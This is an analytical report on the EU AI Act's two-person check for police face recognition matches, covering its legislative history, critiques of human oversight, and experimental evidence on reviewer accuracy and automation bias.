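The groups may have had good reasons for their priorities. If nobody outside a police force knows that it uses a system, nobody can ask how many people verify its matches. Many of the groups also wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, and it would have been awkward to campaign at the same time for a better way of doing it.

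### Parliament's position and the compromise

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's legislative record. Its text required two reviewers for everyone, including the police, which makes Parliament the most powerful institution that formally supported a check without exceptions. Parliament could take this position without considering the Council's exemption, because it was amending the Commission's proposal, which had no exemption, and only had to leave that part unchanged.

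The check was also a small part of what Parliament wanted. Besides the ban on real-time identification, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists a ban on identification from recorded footage, except when police were prosecuting serious crimes and a judge had authorised it. Under those rules, police would have run relatively few searches, and a judge would have considered any search of recorded footage in advance. Parliament's negotiators compromised on both the bans and the check, and the final Act allows many more searches. This makes the second reviewer more important than in Parliament's own plan.

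Nobody seems to have explained publicly why Parliament's negotiators accepted the exemption. The most likely explanation is that they cared more about the bans. Ceraulo and Reis predicted in June 2023 that biometric surveillance and police exemptions would dominate the talks. They also thought Parliament's agreement was fragile, because the centre-right European People's Party had tried to restore exceptions to the ban on real-time identification. With an uncertain majority, the negotiators had reason to focus on a few large demands. The Spanish Presidency's October 2023 package would have settled nearly all the law enforcement exceptions together, which made a single clause in Article 14(5) easy to concede.

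Outside pressure did not focus on the check either. On 8 December 2023, during the final talks, EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) accused member states of trying to exempt police and migration uses from transparency and accountability rules. Biometric Update reported that, after the deal, Svenja Hahn, a German member of Parliament, called the final text an "attack on civil rights", but she was criticising its facial recognition rules in general.

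### National campaigns since 2025

Since the Act's adoption, some opponents have turned to national lawmakers. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan asks its government for stricter rules on police and migration AI, especially remote biometric identification. The group wants a clear procedure for authorising searches of recorded footage, and asks Slovenia not to pass laws that would let police avoid the Act's transparency duties.

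The group does not mention the two-person check, but the same approach would work there. Campaigners would only have to persuade their national parliament not to pass a law lifting the check, which is much easier than getting 27 governments and the European Parliament to reopen Article 14(5). They would, however, have to notice the bill in time.

In Germany, the dispute in 2026 was about who should supervise these authorities. A government bill gave the task to a new chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. At a parliamentary hearing in March, AlgorithmWatch's expert proposed the data protection authorities instead. Sombetzki (2026), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, objected that the federal government has the final say over who leads the agency, whereas parliament elects the federal data protection commissioner.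 Sombetzki also doubted that all three chamber members would have the necessary expertise, because one vice-president was responsible only for energy.

The choice of supervisor could determine how narrow the two-person exemption is in practice. If a police force claimed that a general power to use facial recognition also removed the two-person check, the supervisor would have to decide whether to agree. A supervisor that depends on the government for its leadership may find it harder to tell the police that they need a second reviewer.

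## The case against relying on human oversight

Supporters and opponents of the two-person exemption disagree about whether police need a second reviewer, but both tend to assume that a reviewer can catch the system's mistakes. Other critics doubt this. If people are generally bad at checking a system's output, the number of reviewers matters less than whether the authority should use the system at all.

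Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the fullest case against relying on human oversight. Green examined 41 official documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. They are 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, court rulings and similar texts on American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. Green sorted the documents by what they require and found a problem with each approach.

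| Requirement | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No significant decision by a machine alone | 20 | A person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses, and a nominal role is enough to comply |
| Officials remain free to depart from the output | 14 | People often follow wrong outputs and override right ones |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | No document defines the word, and the usual ingredients do not reliably improve decisions |

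Green puts the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act in the last group. Policies in this group usually require that people can override the system, understand how it works, and are independent enough not to over-rely on it. Article 14(4) contains versions of all three requirements. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, and others in which training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

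### Why the job is so hard

An authority usually buys a system because it does a task better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, so the overseer's new job is harder than the old one. Overseers may also get worse at it over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the necessary skill through practice, and that the AI now does the work that used to give them that practice.

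This argument is stronger for some police tools than for others. Officers can at least compare the two pictures in a face match, but they cannot look up whether a suspect rated as high risk will reoffend. Comparing faces is still hard, because a search through millions of photographs tends to return people who look alike. Even so, the two-person check applies to a task where human review has a reasonable chance of working.

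Green also thinks oversight rules are contradictory, because they rely on algorithms for consistency and on humans for flexibility. The main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence.

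That is a good objection to the court's reasoning, but it does not defeat the case for oversight in general. A face search can give police a name they would never have found otherwise, and a reviewer can still reject the match when the faces differ.

### False security and misplaced blame

Green also argues that oversight rules help authorities introduce tools they could not otherwise defend. If a tool is so unreliable that staff must override it often, the authority should improve it or stop using it. Promising that a human will check each output makes either step seem less urgent. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its job-seeker scoring algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

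The promise of human oversight also affects who is blamed when a system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples come mostly from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored filter problems for weeks, but early headlines blamed human error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how a nurse could similarly be blamed for not catching a chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

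Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a face match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said on television that facial recognition had not failed and that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department's leaders had introduced it despite considerable opposition, even though such technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

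The Detroit detective could have compared the pictures before making an arrest, as anyone could have. Green accepts that operators should bear some responsibility, but less if their superiors had no evidence that staff could do the checking. The case is troubling because only the people who used the system were disciplined, not those who chose it.

The same could happen under the AI Act. The log of a face search must show who verified the match, so the reviewers' names would be easy to find after a wrongful arrest. Lifting the two-person check could leave one officer to take all the blame. But the Act also gives the provider and the police force their own duties, which a court or regulator could enforce. Elish studied how the American public and media assign blame, not how courts do, so the theory does not show that these duties would fail.

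Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. To treat its officers fairly, a police force could likewise wait for an investigation of the system before publicly calling one of them careless.

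### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often works like greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look better for the environment than it is. People who hear the phrase are reassured without learning what the human does. The loop metaphor is also misleading. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no such return path, so saying that someone is "in the loop" does not explain what that person can see or change.

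The law can encourage such claims. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. According to Wilson and colleagues, this gave companies a reason to say that a human played a role in theirs. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect.

*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how common the practice is, but its advice still applies to the two-person check. "Two officers confirm every match" is more specific than "a human is in the loop", but it leaves out how many errors the officers catch.

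### Whether a weak check is better than none

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, agrees that people are unreliable overseers but argues that their oversight still has value, citing a study in which staff overruled many of an algorithm's mistakes. Walter also wrongly claims that Green wants to abandon human oversight altogether, when Green expressly rejects leaving the decisions to machines.

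The table uses the Detroit figure to show how much a weak check could achieve. It starts with 100 matches, 96 of them wrong, and shows how many wrong matches would remain after review, using invented success rates for the reviewers.

| Reviewers | Each catches 90% of errors | Each catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| One | 10 | 48 |
| Two, whose mistakes are independent | 1 | 24 |
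| Two, the second copying the first | 10 | 48 |

A reviewer who misses half the errors would still spare 48 people a visit from the police. A second reviewer would spare another 24, but only if the two judged separately. Real pairs of reviewers would probably fall between the last two rows, because a close lookalike can fool both of them.

This reply assumes that police would use the system anyway. Green's argument is strongest when a parliament allows face searches only because someone has promised it careful human review, since without that promise there would be no system and no wrong matches from it. But where national law already lets police search faces, the exemption removes a reviewer and leaves the system running, so Green's doubts about reviewers are a poor reason to support the exemption.

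Writing about the drafts of the AI Act in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) found no stated reason why biometric systems need two overseers. Laux argued that a rule meant to improve accuracy should add a third, since two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments. That is a good point about majority votes, but Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm the match, so either can block it. This can reduce false matches without a third person, but police also lose more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, two independent reviewers will together reject nearly one in five.

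Laux suggests that the rule also serves to guard against bad incentives, much as a jury of twelve protects against a corrupt juror. A detective under pressure to close a case may want a match to be right. On this view, a country should be most reluctant to waive the rule where the investigator would be the only reviewer left.

### Whether Article 14 already answers the criticism

Defenders of the Act can say that Green's criticism applies to weaker laws. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively, and Baum and Laux read this as demanding more than a human's presence. If that is right, a police force whose reviewers approve everything is breaking the law, and the remedy is to enforce the Act.

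Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. Laux thought that reading such a duty into the Commission's proposal would go too far, and the adopted article does not add one. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also describe the division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A police force could therefore sincerely believe that its oversight is effective without having measured it. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias may eventually help.

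### Banning the use

Some critics conclude that governments should ban certain uses. Green wants to ban police facial recognition, and lists the scholars Hartzog, Selinger and Stark, along with Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and Fight for the Future, as holding similar views. They object mainly to the tracking of people, rather than to wrong matches. A system that never made a mistake would be even better at tracking people through a city, and competent reviewers would make the system harder to argue against.

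A ban would make the two-person exemption irrelevant, because police would have no matches to verify. Without a ban, supporters of this view have little reason to see the second reviewer as a solution, but they can still oppose the exemption in order to limit the damage.

The main drawback of a ban is the loss of real benefits. Police might fail to identify the burglar on the private camera, or the man who threatened the railway station. Green accepts that algorithms can sometimes make more accurate, fair and consistent predictions than officials, and opposes a ban on all government algorithms. The case for a ban also depends on how much one fears surveillance, and studies of reviewers can't settle that. The case seems much stronger for live cameras that scan every passer-by than for a search that starts from a picture of one suspect.

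### Requiring proof before use

Green, Walter and an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine all call for evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. Under Green's proposal, an authority that wants to use an AI tool must first show that the tool suits the decision. The more a decision needs individual judgment, and the less reliable the tool is, the smaller the tool's role should be. Researchers would then test how people use the tool, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would work with it. The default assumption would be that oversight fails. After the launch, the authority would keep monitoring the oversight, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

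Walter would add the tests to the conformity assessment and compare results with and without human intervention. The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised controlled trials. If human oversight fails the test, Walter wants a mechanism to limit or prohibit it, while the opinion piece says that a system should not go into use in its current form if overseers cannot prevent its biases. For police, holding back the system is much safer, because removing a reviewer who misses most errors would leave those errors in place.

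Laux warns that such tests work best where people agree on what a good result is, and such agreement is difficult to reach on fairness. Face matching is one of the easier cases, because testers can use pictures of people whose identity they know. A government that wanted to lift the two-person check could have one officer, and then two, review the same set of matches. If the second officer caught almost no errors that the first had missed, the exemption would be reasonable. If even two officers missed many errors, that would be a more serious problem than the exemption.

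### Moving oversight to the institution

In the second stage of Green's proposal, the authority publishes its justification and a democratic body approves or rejects the tool. The model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on the purpose and effects of any surveillance technology, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the city council's approval before they use it. Leaders who had to defend a system in public would find it harder to blame a detective later.

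Laux would keep individual overseers but design institutions on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. Auditors would rotate so that they do not grow too close to the companies they check, several bodies would share power, and people could challenge decisions in court. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly calls for "structured distrust", with chances to verify and challenge a system throughout its life.

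The two-person exemption already contains a small part of this idea, since only a law can lift the check. But Article 14(5) does not require the legislature to see evidence or publish its reasons. A country could add both requirements and make its exemption expire after a few years unless new figures supported it. It could also require a substitute safeguard, in line with an EDPS (2026) checklist on automated decision-making that recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high.

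Institutional approval has its own weaknesses. A majority may approve a system that mostly harms a minority, and police will want to keep parts of their justification secret. Approval also comes before the system is used, so a parliament that lets police use facial recognition cannot catch an individual match that identifies the wrong person.

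## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Reviewers catch some of a face recognition system's errors but miss many. They also do worse after seeing a wrong answer from the system or a colleague. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with faces, so it applies more directly to the two-person check in Article 14(5) than to the scores and recommendations that a single official may review.

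No experiment described below had two police officers separately verify the same alerts, so the value of the second reviewer has to be inferred from studies of people working alone, of pairs, and of forensic examiners who check each other's conclusions.

### How well people compare strangers' faces

*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that people in laboratory tests who judge whether two pictures show the same stranger have an average accuracy of 60 to 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They make these errors even though both pictures are on the screen together and usually of good quality. Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, so they tend to assume that comparing pictures of a stranger is easy too.

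Officials who compare faces for a living also make errors. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. The officers had ten seconds to compare each student posing as an applicant with a photo on a laptop. They accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6 per cent of the genuine ones.

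The test was easier than real work in some ways. The photos were only days old, and the researchers picked each impostor from a small group of students, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them. The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but those with long experience did no better than recent recruits. On a standard test of 40 pairs of faces, the officers scored 79 per cent, against 81 per cent for the general population.

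White and colleagues suggest that experience doesn't help because officers rarely learn whether they were right. Police reviewers get slightly more feedback, since officers who stop the wrong person will often find out. But if a reviewer rejects a correct match, officers don't stop the suspect and nobody learns of the mistake.

Many of the experiments on faces test whether people can tell if two pictures show the same person, which is an easier problem than the one a police search raises. The task resembles the one at an automated passport gate, where a human operator can override the system, according to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. The two-person check does not apply to such gates because they only verify identity.

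### Why a database search makes the task harder

If the person in the picture is not in the database, every face on the list that a search returns is a lookalike.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people use such lists. They took real Australian passport photos and used commercial software to search more than a million others for similar faces. Participants saw one photo above eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or decide that there was none. Half the lists contained a match. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports how "super-recognisers", people exceptionally good at recognising faces, later did on the same kind of test.

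| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers who used such software at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |
| Super-recognisers | 7 | 76% |

The officers checked about 60 such lists per working day on average, yet they did no better than people who had never seen one. Scores among the passport staff as a whole ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so the outcome for an applicant or a suspect could depend heavily on who was on duty.

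The examiners missed the right face about as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick a wrong one. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill in police work, because a wrong pick can lead officers to an innocent person. With groups of only seven, however, the difference between examiners and super-recognisers could easily be chance.

These results probably apply to police searches better than the passport desk test does, though not exactly. Most security footage is far less clear than passport photos, which would make the police task harder. Face recognition software has also improved a great deal since 2015, so the right face is more likely to be on the list, but the wrong faces still resemble the suspect.

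Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real police system in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, an Italian experiment that imitated SARI, the face search system used by the country's police. SARI searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, without deciding whether any of them is a match. The 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in a list of 50. They could put any candidate next to the original picture.

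When the right face was missing, participants still picked somebody in 22 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the screen layout and on whether they saw similarity percentages. They made fewer wrong picks with a grid of faces (28 per cent) than with one face at a time or a column of four (about 40 per cent). People who saw one face at a time, with percentages that the researchers had told them to ignore, did worst. Each group had only 20 members, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain. The effect of the layout is more certain, and it supports the rule in Article 14 that makes the provider responsible for the screen.

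### What a reviewer should not know

In the burglary example, the database returned a man with an old conviction for theft. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how such information affects a reviewer. They showed 149 American adults surveillance camera pictures of real suspects. Each picture came with three candidates who looked similar to the suspect but were presumably innocent, and participants could answer that none of them matched.

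In one task, the researchers randomly assigned invented histories to the candidates. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the coast guard. About 57 per cent of participants picked a candidate, and about half of those picked the one with similar crimes, compared with the third expected by chance. In the other task, the candidates had invented confidence scores, and 74 per cent of participants picked a candidate. The scores affected how similar participants thought the faces looked, but not whom they picked.

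The high error rates call for some caution, because the right answer was always "none of them" and most participants did badly on an attention check. The comparison between the two tasks is also unreliable, since all the faces in the first were Black and all those in the second were white. The effect of the criminal record is easier to trust, because the researchers assigned the record at random.

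A burglary record may make a man more likely to be the burglar, but the detective can take that into account after the faces have been compared. If the record has already influenced the reviewer's comparison, the detective will count it twice.

### How a verdict changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who knows what the software concluded no longer starts from a neutral position. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to compare 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or a human. Each pair carried both labels equally often across the volunteers, so the labels did not indicate the correct answer.

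Volunteers wrongly accepted 19 per cent of the non-matching pairs when they saw no label, 25 per cent when they saw the label "same person", and 17 per cent when they saw "different people".

Howard and colleagues then tested whether a label distracts people, so that they notice fewer differences between the faces, or changes how much resemblance they require before they say "same". After reading "same person", the volunteers required less resemblance, but they could still tell the faces apart about as well as before. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore do little, because the volunteers' errors did not come from carelessness.

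The effect was nearly the same when the label supposedly came from a human, even though volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's judgment than a computer's. This is the most important result for the two-person check, because a second officer who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match is in much the same position as a volunteer who reads "same person".

Telling people to ignore a system's verdict does not seem to stop it from influencing them. Fysh and Bindemann found that people took the verdict into account even after such instructions, according to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann conclude that overruling a wrong verdict is harder than reaching the right one without help. Poor images may increase the system's influence. *COVID-19 masks increase the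 influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when a mask hid part of the face. If blurred footage has the same effect, reviewers will rely more on the system when it is more likely to be wrong.

Later experiments used more realistic systems, which were right more than nine times in ten. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether pairs of faces matched, first alone and then again after seeing the verdict of a system that was right 92 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent. But accuracy fell on the pairs that the system got wrong, because people gave up correct answers. They switched to the wrong verdict in a third of such cases when they had been guessing, and in about one in fifteen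 when they had been sure.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports three experiments in which people comparing two faces were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. When the researchers made pairs of different people rare, participants said "match" more readily, though their accuracy did not change significantly. As police systems improve and false alerts become rarer, reviewers may similarly get used to confirming matches.

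### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

A reviewer is most useful if the faces that fool the software do not fool the reviewer. The first of the two 2026 papers by Kokje and colleagues mentioned above allows a direct comparison between people and the software. In its last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs of faces before seeing the AI's verdict. If the AI disagreed, they were shown its verdict and could change their answer.

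People's first answers, given before they saw the AI's verdict, were wrong 11 per cent of the time on pairs that the AI got right and 26 per cent of the time on pairs that it got wrong. The verdict cannot have caused this difference, which arises because some pairs are hard for both humans and machines.

Judging first did help people keep their own answers. When they were right and the AI then contradicted them, they kept their answer in 84 per cent of cases. Yet overall accuracy was no better than when the AI's verdict was on the screen from the start. If a person and the AI made the same mistake, the person saw no disagreement and had no reason to look again. The AI made few errors in the experiment, so these percentages are rough.

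Pairs of people have a similar limit. Howard and colleagues summarise work by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs compared faces better than individuals did, but no better than their stronger member, or less well than two people with unrelated errors should.

Combining judgments statistically has looked more promising. In a 2018 study that Kokje and colleagues cite, Phillips and colleagues combined the independent ratings of one facial examiner and an algorithm and got every answer right on their test. Police could use this method as an extra filter, but it cannot replace the second reviewer, because Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm the match.

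### What happened in London and Detroit

Volunteers in laboratory studies know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers. Field evidence avoids this problem, but there is much less of it.

The best-known study is Fussey and Murray's 2019 report on the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. They observed six trials in which cameras scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist. The system produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Police rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system had misidentified 14 of the people stopped.

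The reviewers rejected 16 alerts, more than a third of the total, but nobody knows how many of those were false. If all 16 were, the reviewers still let through at least 14 of 30 false alerts, or 47 per cent. If some of the 16 were correct, the share of false alerts they let through was higher.

The technology has changed since those trials. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces. At that rate, a reviewer would rarely see a false alert. The figure is the force's own, and it covers live cameras with a chosen watchlist, not searches that start from a blurred picture of a suspect. It still means that the 2019 results are a poor estimate of how often London's system errs today, though they remain useful evidence of how officers treat false alerts.

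Wrongful arrests are the most serious failures of human review. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, and described officers who had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. These cases cannot be used to calculate how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody counts the wrong matches that reviewers reject.

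The Detroit case shows how a second check can fail. Police showed a security contractor a photo line-up that included the man the software had matched, and the contractor picked him. The contractor had seen only footage of the theft, so he was comparing the same poor images with a face the software had chosen for its resemblance to them. His choice looked like separate confirmation, but he was very likely to repeat the software's mistake.

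American practice may not carry over fully to Europe, where training and the rules of evidence differ. A 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

### Risk scores and other recommendations

Reviewers of risk scores have no second picture to compare, and the evidence on such tasks is not encouraging.

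In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked more than 500 online workers to predict whether American defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Some workers saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their predictions, but the algorithm alone did better, and the workers could not reliably tell when it was accurate. The score also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants. The workers were not judges and had only a short profile of each defendant. A judge who hears the defendant speak has more information, but won't necessarily make a better prediction.

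In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, some 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

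The experiment gives the asylum office a reason to take the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) seriously, because discrimination can usually be seen only by comparing many files.

Expertise does not remove automation bias either. Bauer cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI help, 45.5 per cent were due to automation bias. This is a share of their errors, not of all scans, and it does not show that the AI made them less accurate overall, since it may have prevented more errors than it caused. Experts can check the image when they review scans or faces, but they have nothing comparable to check when they review predictions about reoffending, so the study may make oversight of risk scores look easier than it is.

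### What a second reviewer could add

All figures in this example are invented. Cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a watchlist. The system flags nine of the ten, along with 100 people who are not on the list. A first reviewer confirms 20 per cent of the false alerts and 90 per cent of the true ones. A second reviewer then checks the alerts the first confirmed.

| Stage | False alerts remaining | True alerts remaining | Share of alerts that are right |
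|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| One reviewer | 20 | about 8 | 29% |
| Second reviewer with independent errors | 4 | about 7 | 65% |
| Second reviewer who repeats 70% of the first's errors | 14 | 7 or 8 | about a third |

The first row shows why human review can still help even when a system is more accurate alone than the people who use it, as in the study by Hua and colleagues. The system in the example is even more accurate than the one in that study, classifying 99.9 per cent of passers-by correctly, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are wrong because so few passers-by are on the list. Half the pairs in the study matched, so participants had many chances to wrongly overrule a correct "same". Reviewers of live alerts can only reject matches, not add them, and in the example most of the matches they reject are wrong.

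An independent second reviewer saves 16 people from being wrongly stopped, but also lets roughly one person on the watchlist go. That is clearly worthwhile if the list contains people with unpaid fines, but it may not be if the list contains someone who has threatened to attack a railway station. A second reviewer who usually repeats the first one's errors saves only six people from a wrongful stop.

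The second review also takes less time than the first. The second reviewer sees about 28 cases instead of 109. At two minutes each, this takes just under an hour, compared with more than three and a half hours for the first reviewer. The staffing argument against a second review is therefore weaker than it would be if the work doubled.

The 70 per cent is an assumption, but an experiment by Howard and colleagues gives some indication of what the real figure might be. In it, the label "same person" raised wrong acceptances only from 19 to 25 per cent. An effect of that size would leave five false alerts in the example instead of four.

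A workplace can add much stronger pressure to agree. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only empirical study of how firearms examiners verify each other's conclusions, which used real European casework. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher if that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion, and the difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. If the same ratio held for face matches, about 11 false alerts would remain. Comparing firearms evidence differs from matching faces, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes a figure well above five plausible.

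Even a second reviewer who knows nothing about the first would probably do worse than the independent row suggests, because the 20 remaining false alerts are likely to include the closest lookalikes.

The benefit of a second reviewer also shrinks as the system improves. At London's reported rate, scanning 100,000 passers-by would produce fewer than one false alert. A second reviewer would then catch almost nothing, and a government could reasonably give this as a reason for lifting the check. But it would have to show that its own system performs that well on its own cameras, and the argument would not extend to searches that use poor-quality images.

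### What "separately" has to mean

The evidence favours the stricter reading of "separately", under which each reviewer reaches and records a conclusion before learning the other's. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* calls a check without this safeguard "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it suggests an independent confirmation that never took place. That is slightly overstated for face matches, since a reviewer who knows the first answer can still notice a glaring difference. But a court or a detective could easily place too much trust in a match because two reviewers had signed it.

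If the second reviewer receives only the cases that the first has confirmed, they can infer the first reviewer's answer even when it is hidden. A force could prevent this by mixing in cases that the first reviewer rejected. Adding 28 of them in the example would double the second reviewer's work to about two hours. The force could add fewer, or use pairs of faces that it knows to be different, which would also show how often its reviewers are wrong.

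Another solution is to send every alert to both reviewers at the same time, so that each judges it without knowing the other's answer. The second reviewer then sees all 109 alerts, but simultaneous review also saves time in an emergency.

Both reviewers should see little more than the faces. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding candidates' personal histories and the system's scores, shuffling the order of the list, and having a qualified colleague verify the result without knowing the first reviewer's judgment. A less strict version reveals the scores after the reviewer has recorded an answer and documents any change to that answer. An inspector could learn far more from that record than from a log containing only two names.

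Rank also matters, given the firearms study. A constable checking an inspector's match should at least not know who made it. Where that is impossible, as in a small station, another force could check the images.

An officer alone on a night shift has fewer options but can look again later. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that combining several decisions by the same person improves accuracy. This would not satisfy the two-person check in Article 14(5), but a country that waives that check could require a second look instead. A second look won't help much if the officer finds the same lookalike convincing every time.

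### Competence, training and time

Article 14(5) requires both competence and training, but training improves competence less than one might expect. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that courses lasting hours or days improve face matching by around 6 per cent or not at all. Nearly all the Sydney passport officers had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature, but they still did no better than the public. Practice with immediate feedback has shown more promise, though the gains are modest.

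Selecting reviewers for ability appears to help much more than training them. Individual scores differ widely and stay fairly stable from one test to the next, so a police force could test its staff and assign the best scorers to review matches. Facial examiners outscored ordinary passport officers by about 20 percentage points, several times what a typical course adds. Some of that gap may come from the examiners' longer training and from working alongside other specialists, and the 2015 study could not separate these effects from talent.

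Giving reviewers a few extra seconds makes little difference to their accuracy. Hua and colleagues showed people faces for two, five or ten seconds, and accuracy with the system's help rose only from 78 to 80 per cent. The faces disappeared before people answered, so the experiment did not measure how well a reviewer could do with several minutes and the pictures still on the screen. Reviewers will not have several minutes at passport control, where staff may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller.

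When an investigation lasts for weeks, police have time for a more thorough check. They can send images from month-old burglary footage to a facial examiner, who may spend days on them, and then to a second examiner who has not seen the first one's report. Examiners are expensive and few, but a force needs them only for the matches it intends to act on. A force that relies on ordinary officers instead should test them first, because a training certificate does not show that an officer can tell two similar faces apart.

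## Whether other laws already require a human check

None of the other EU rules discussed here requires two people to verify the same face match, as Article 14(5) does. Several do forbid serious decisions that rest on a system's output alone, and defenders of the exemption can point to them. Lifting the two-person check would do less damage if another law made somebody examine a face match before police acted on it. But some of these rules do not apply at a border at all, and most restrict only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The two-person check also covers smaller steps, such as sending a patrol to someone's home.

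### Searches of recorded footage

Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, police need authorisation to run facial recognition on recorded footage when searching for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it.

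The European Commission's *Article 26* contains one exception, which lets police make the initial identification of a potential suspect without authorisation if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The burglary search probably qualifies, because police have a picture of the burglar but no name. Once they had a name, they would need authorisation to search a station's recordings for where the man had gone. So a wrong match can first draw an innocent person into the investigation without a judge's involvement.

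A judge would be a poor substitute for a second reviewer, because the judge decides whether police may use the system, often before any match exists, and Article 26(10) does not require the judge to compare faces. Under Recital 95, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, police should search only a closed set of lawfully obtained footage. This limit may reduce the number of searches, and therefore of wrong matches, but it does not affect how anyone reviews the matches.

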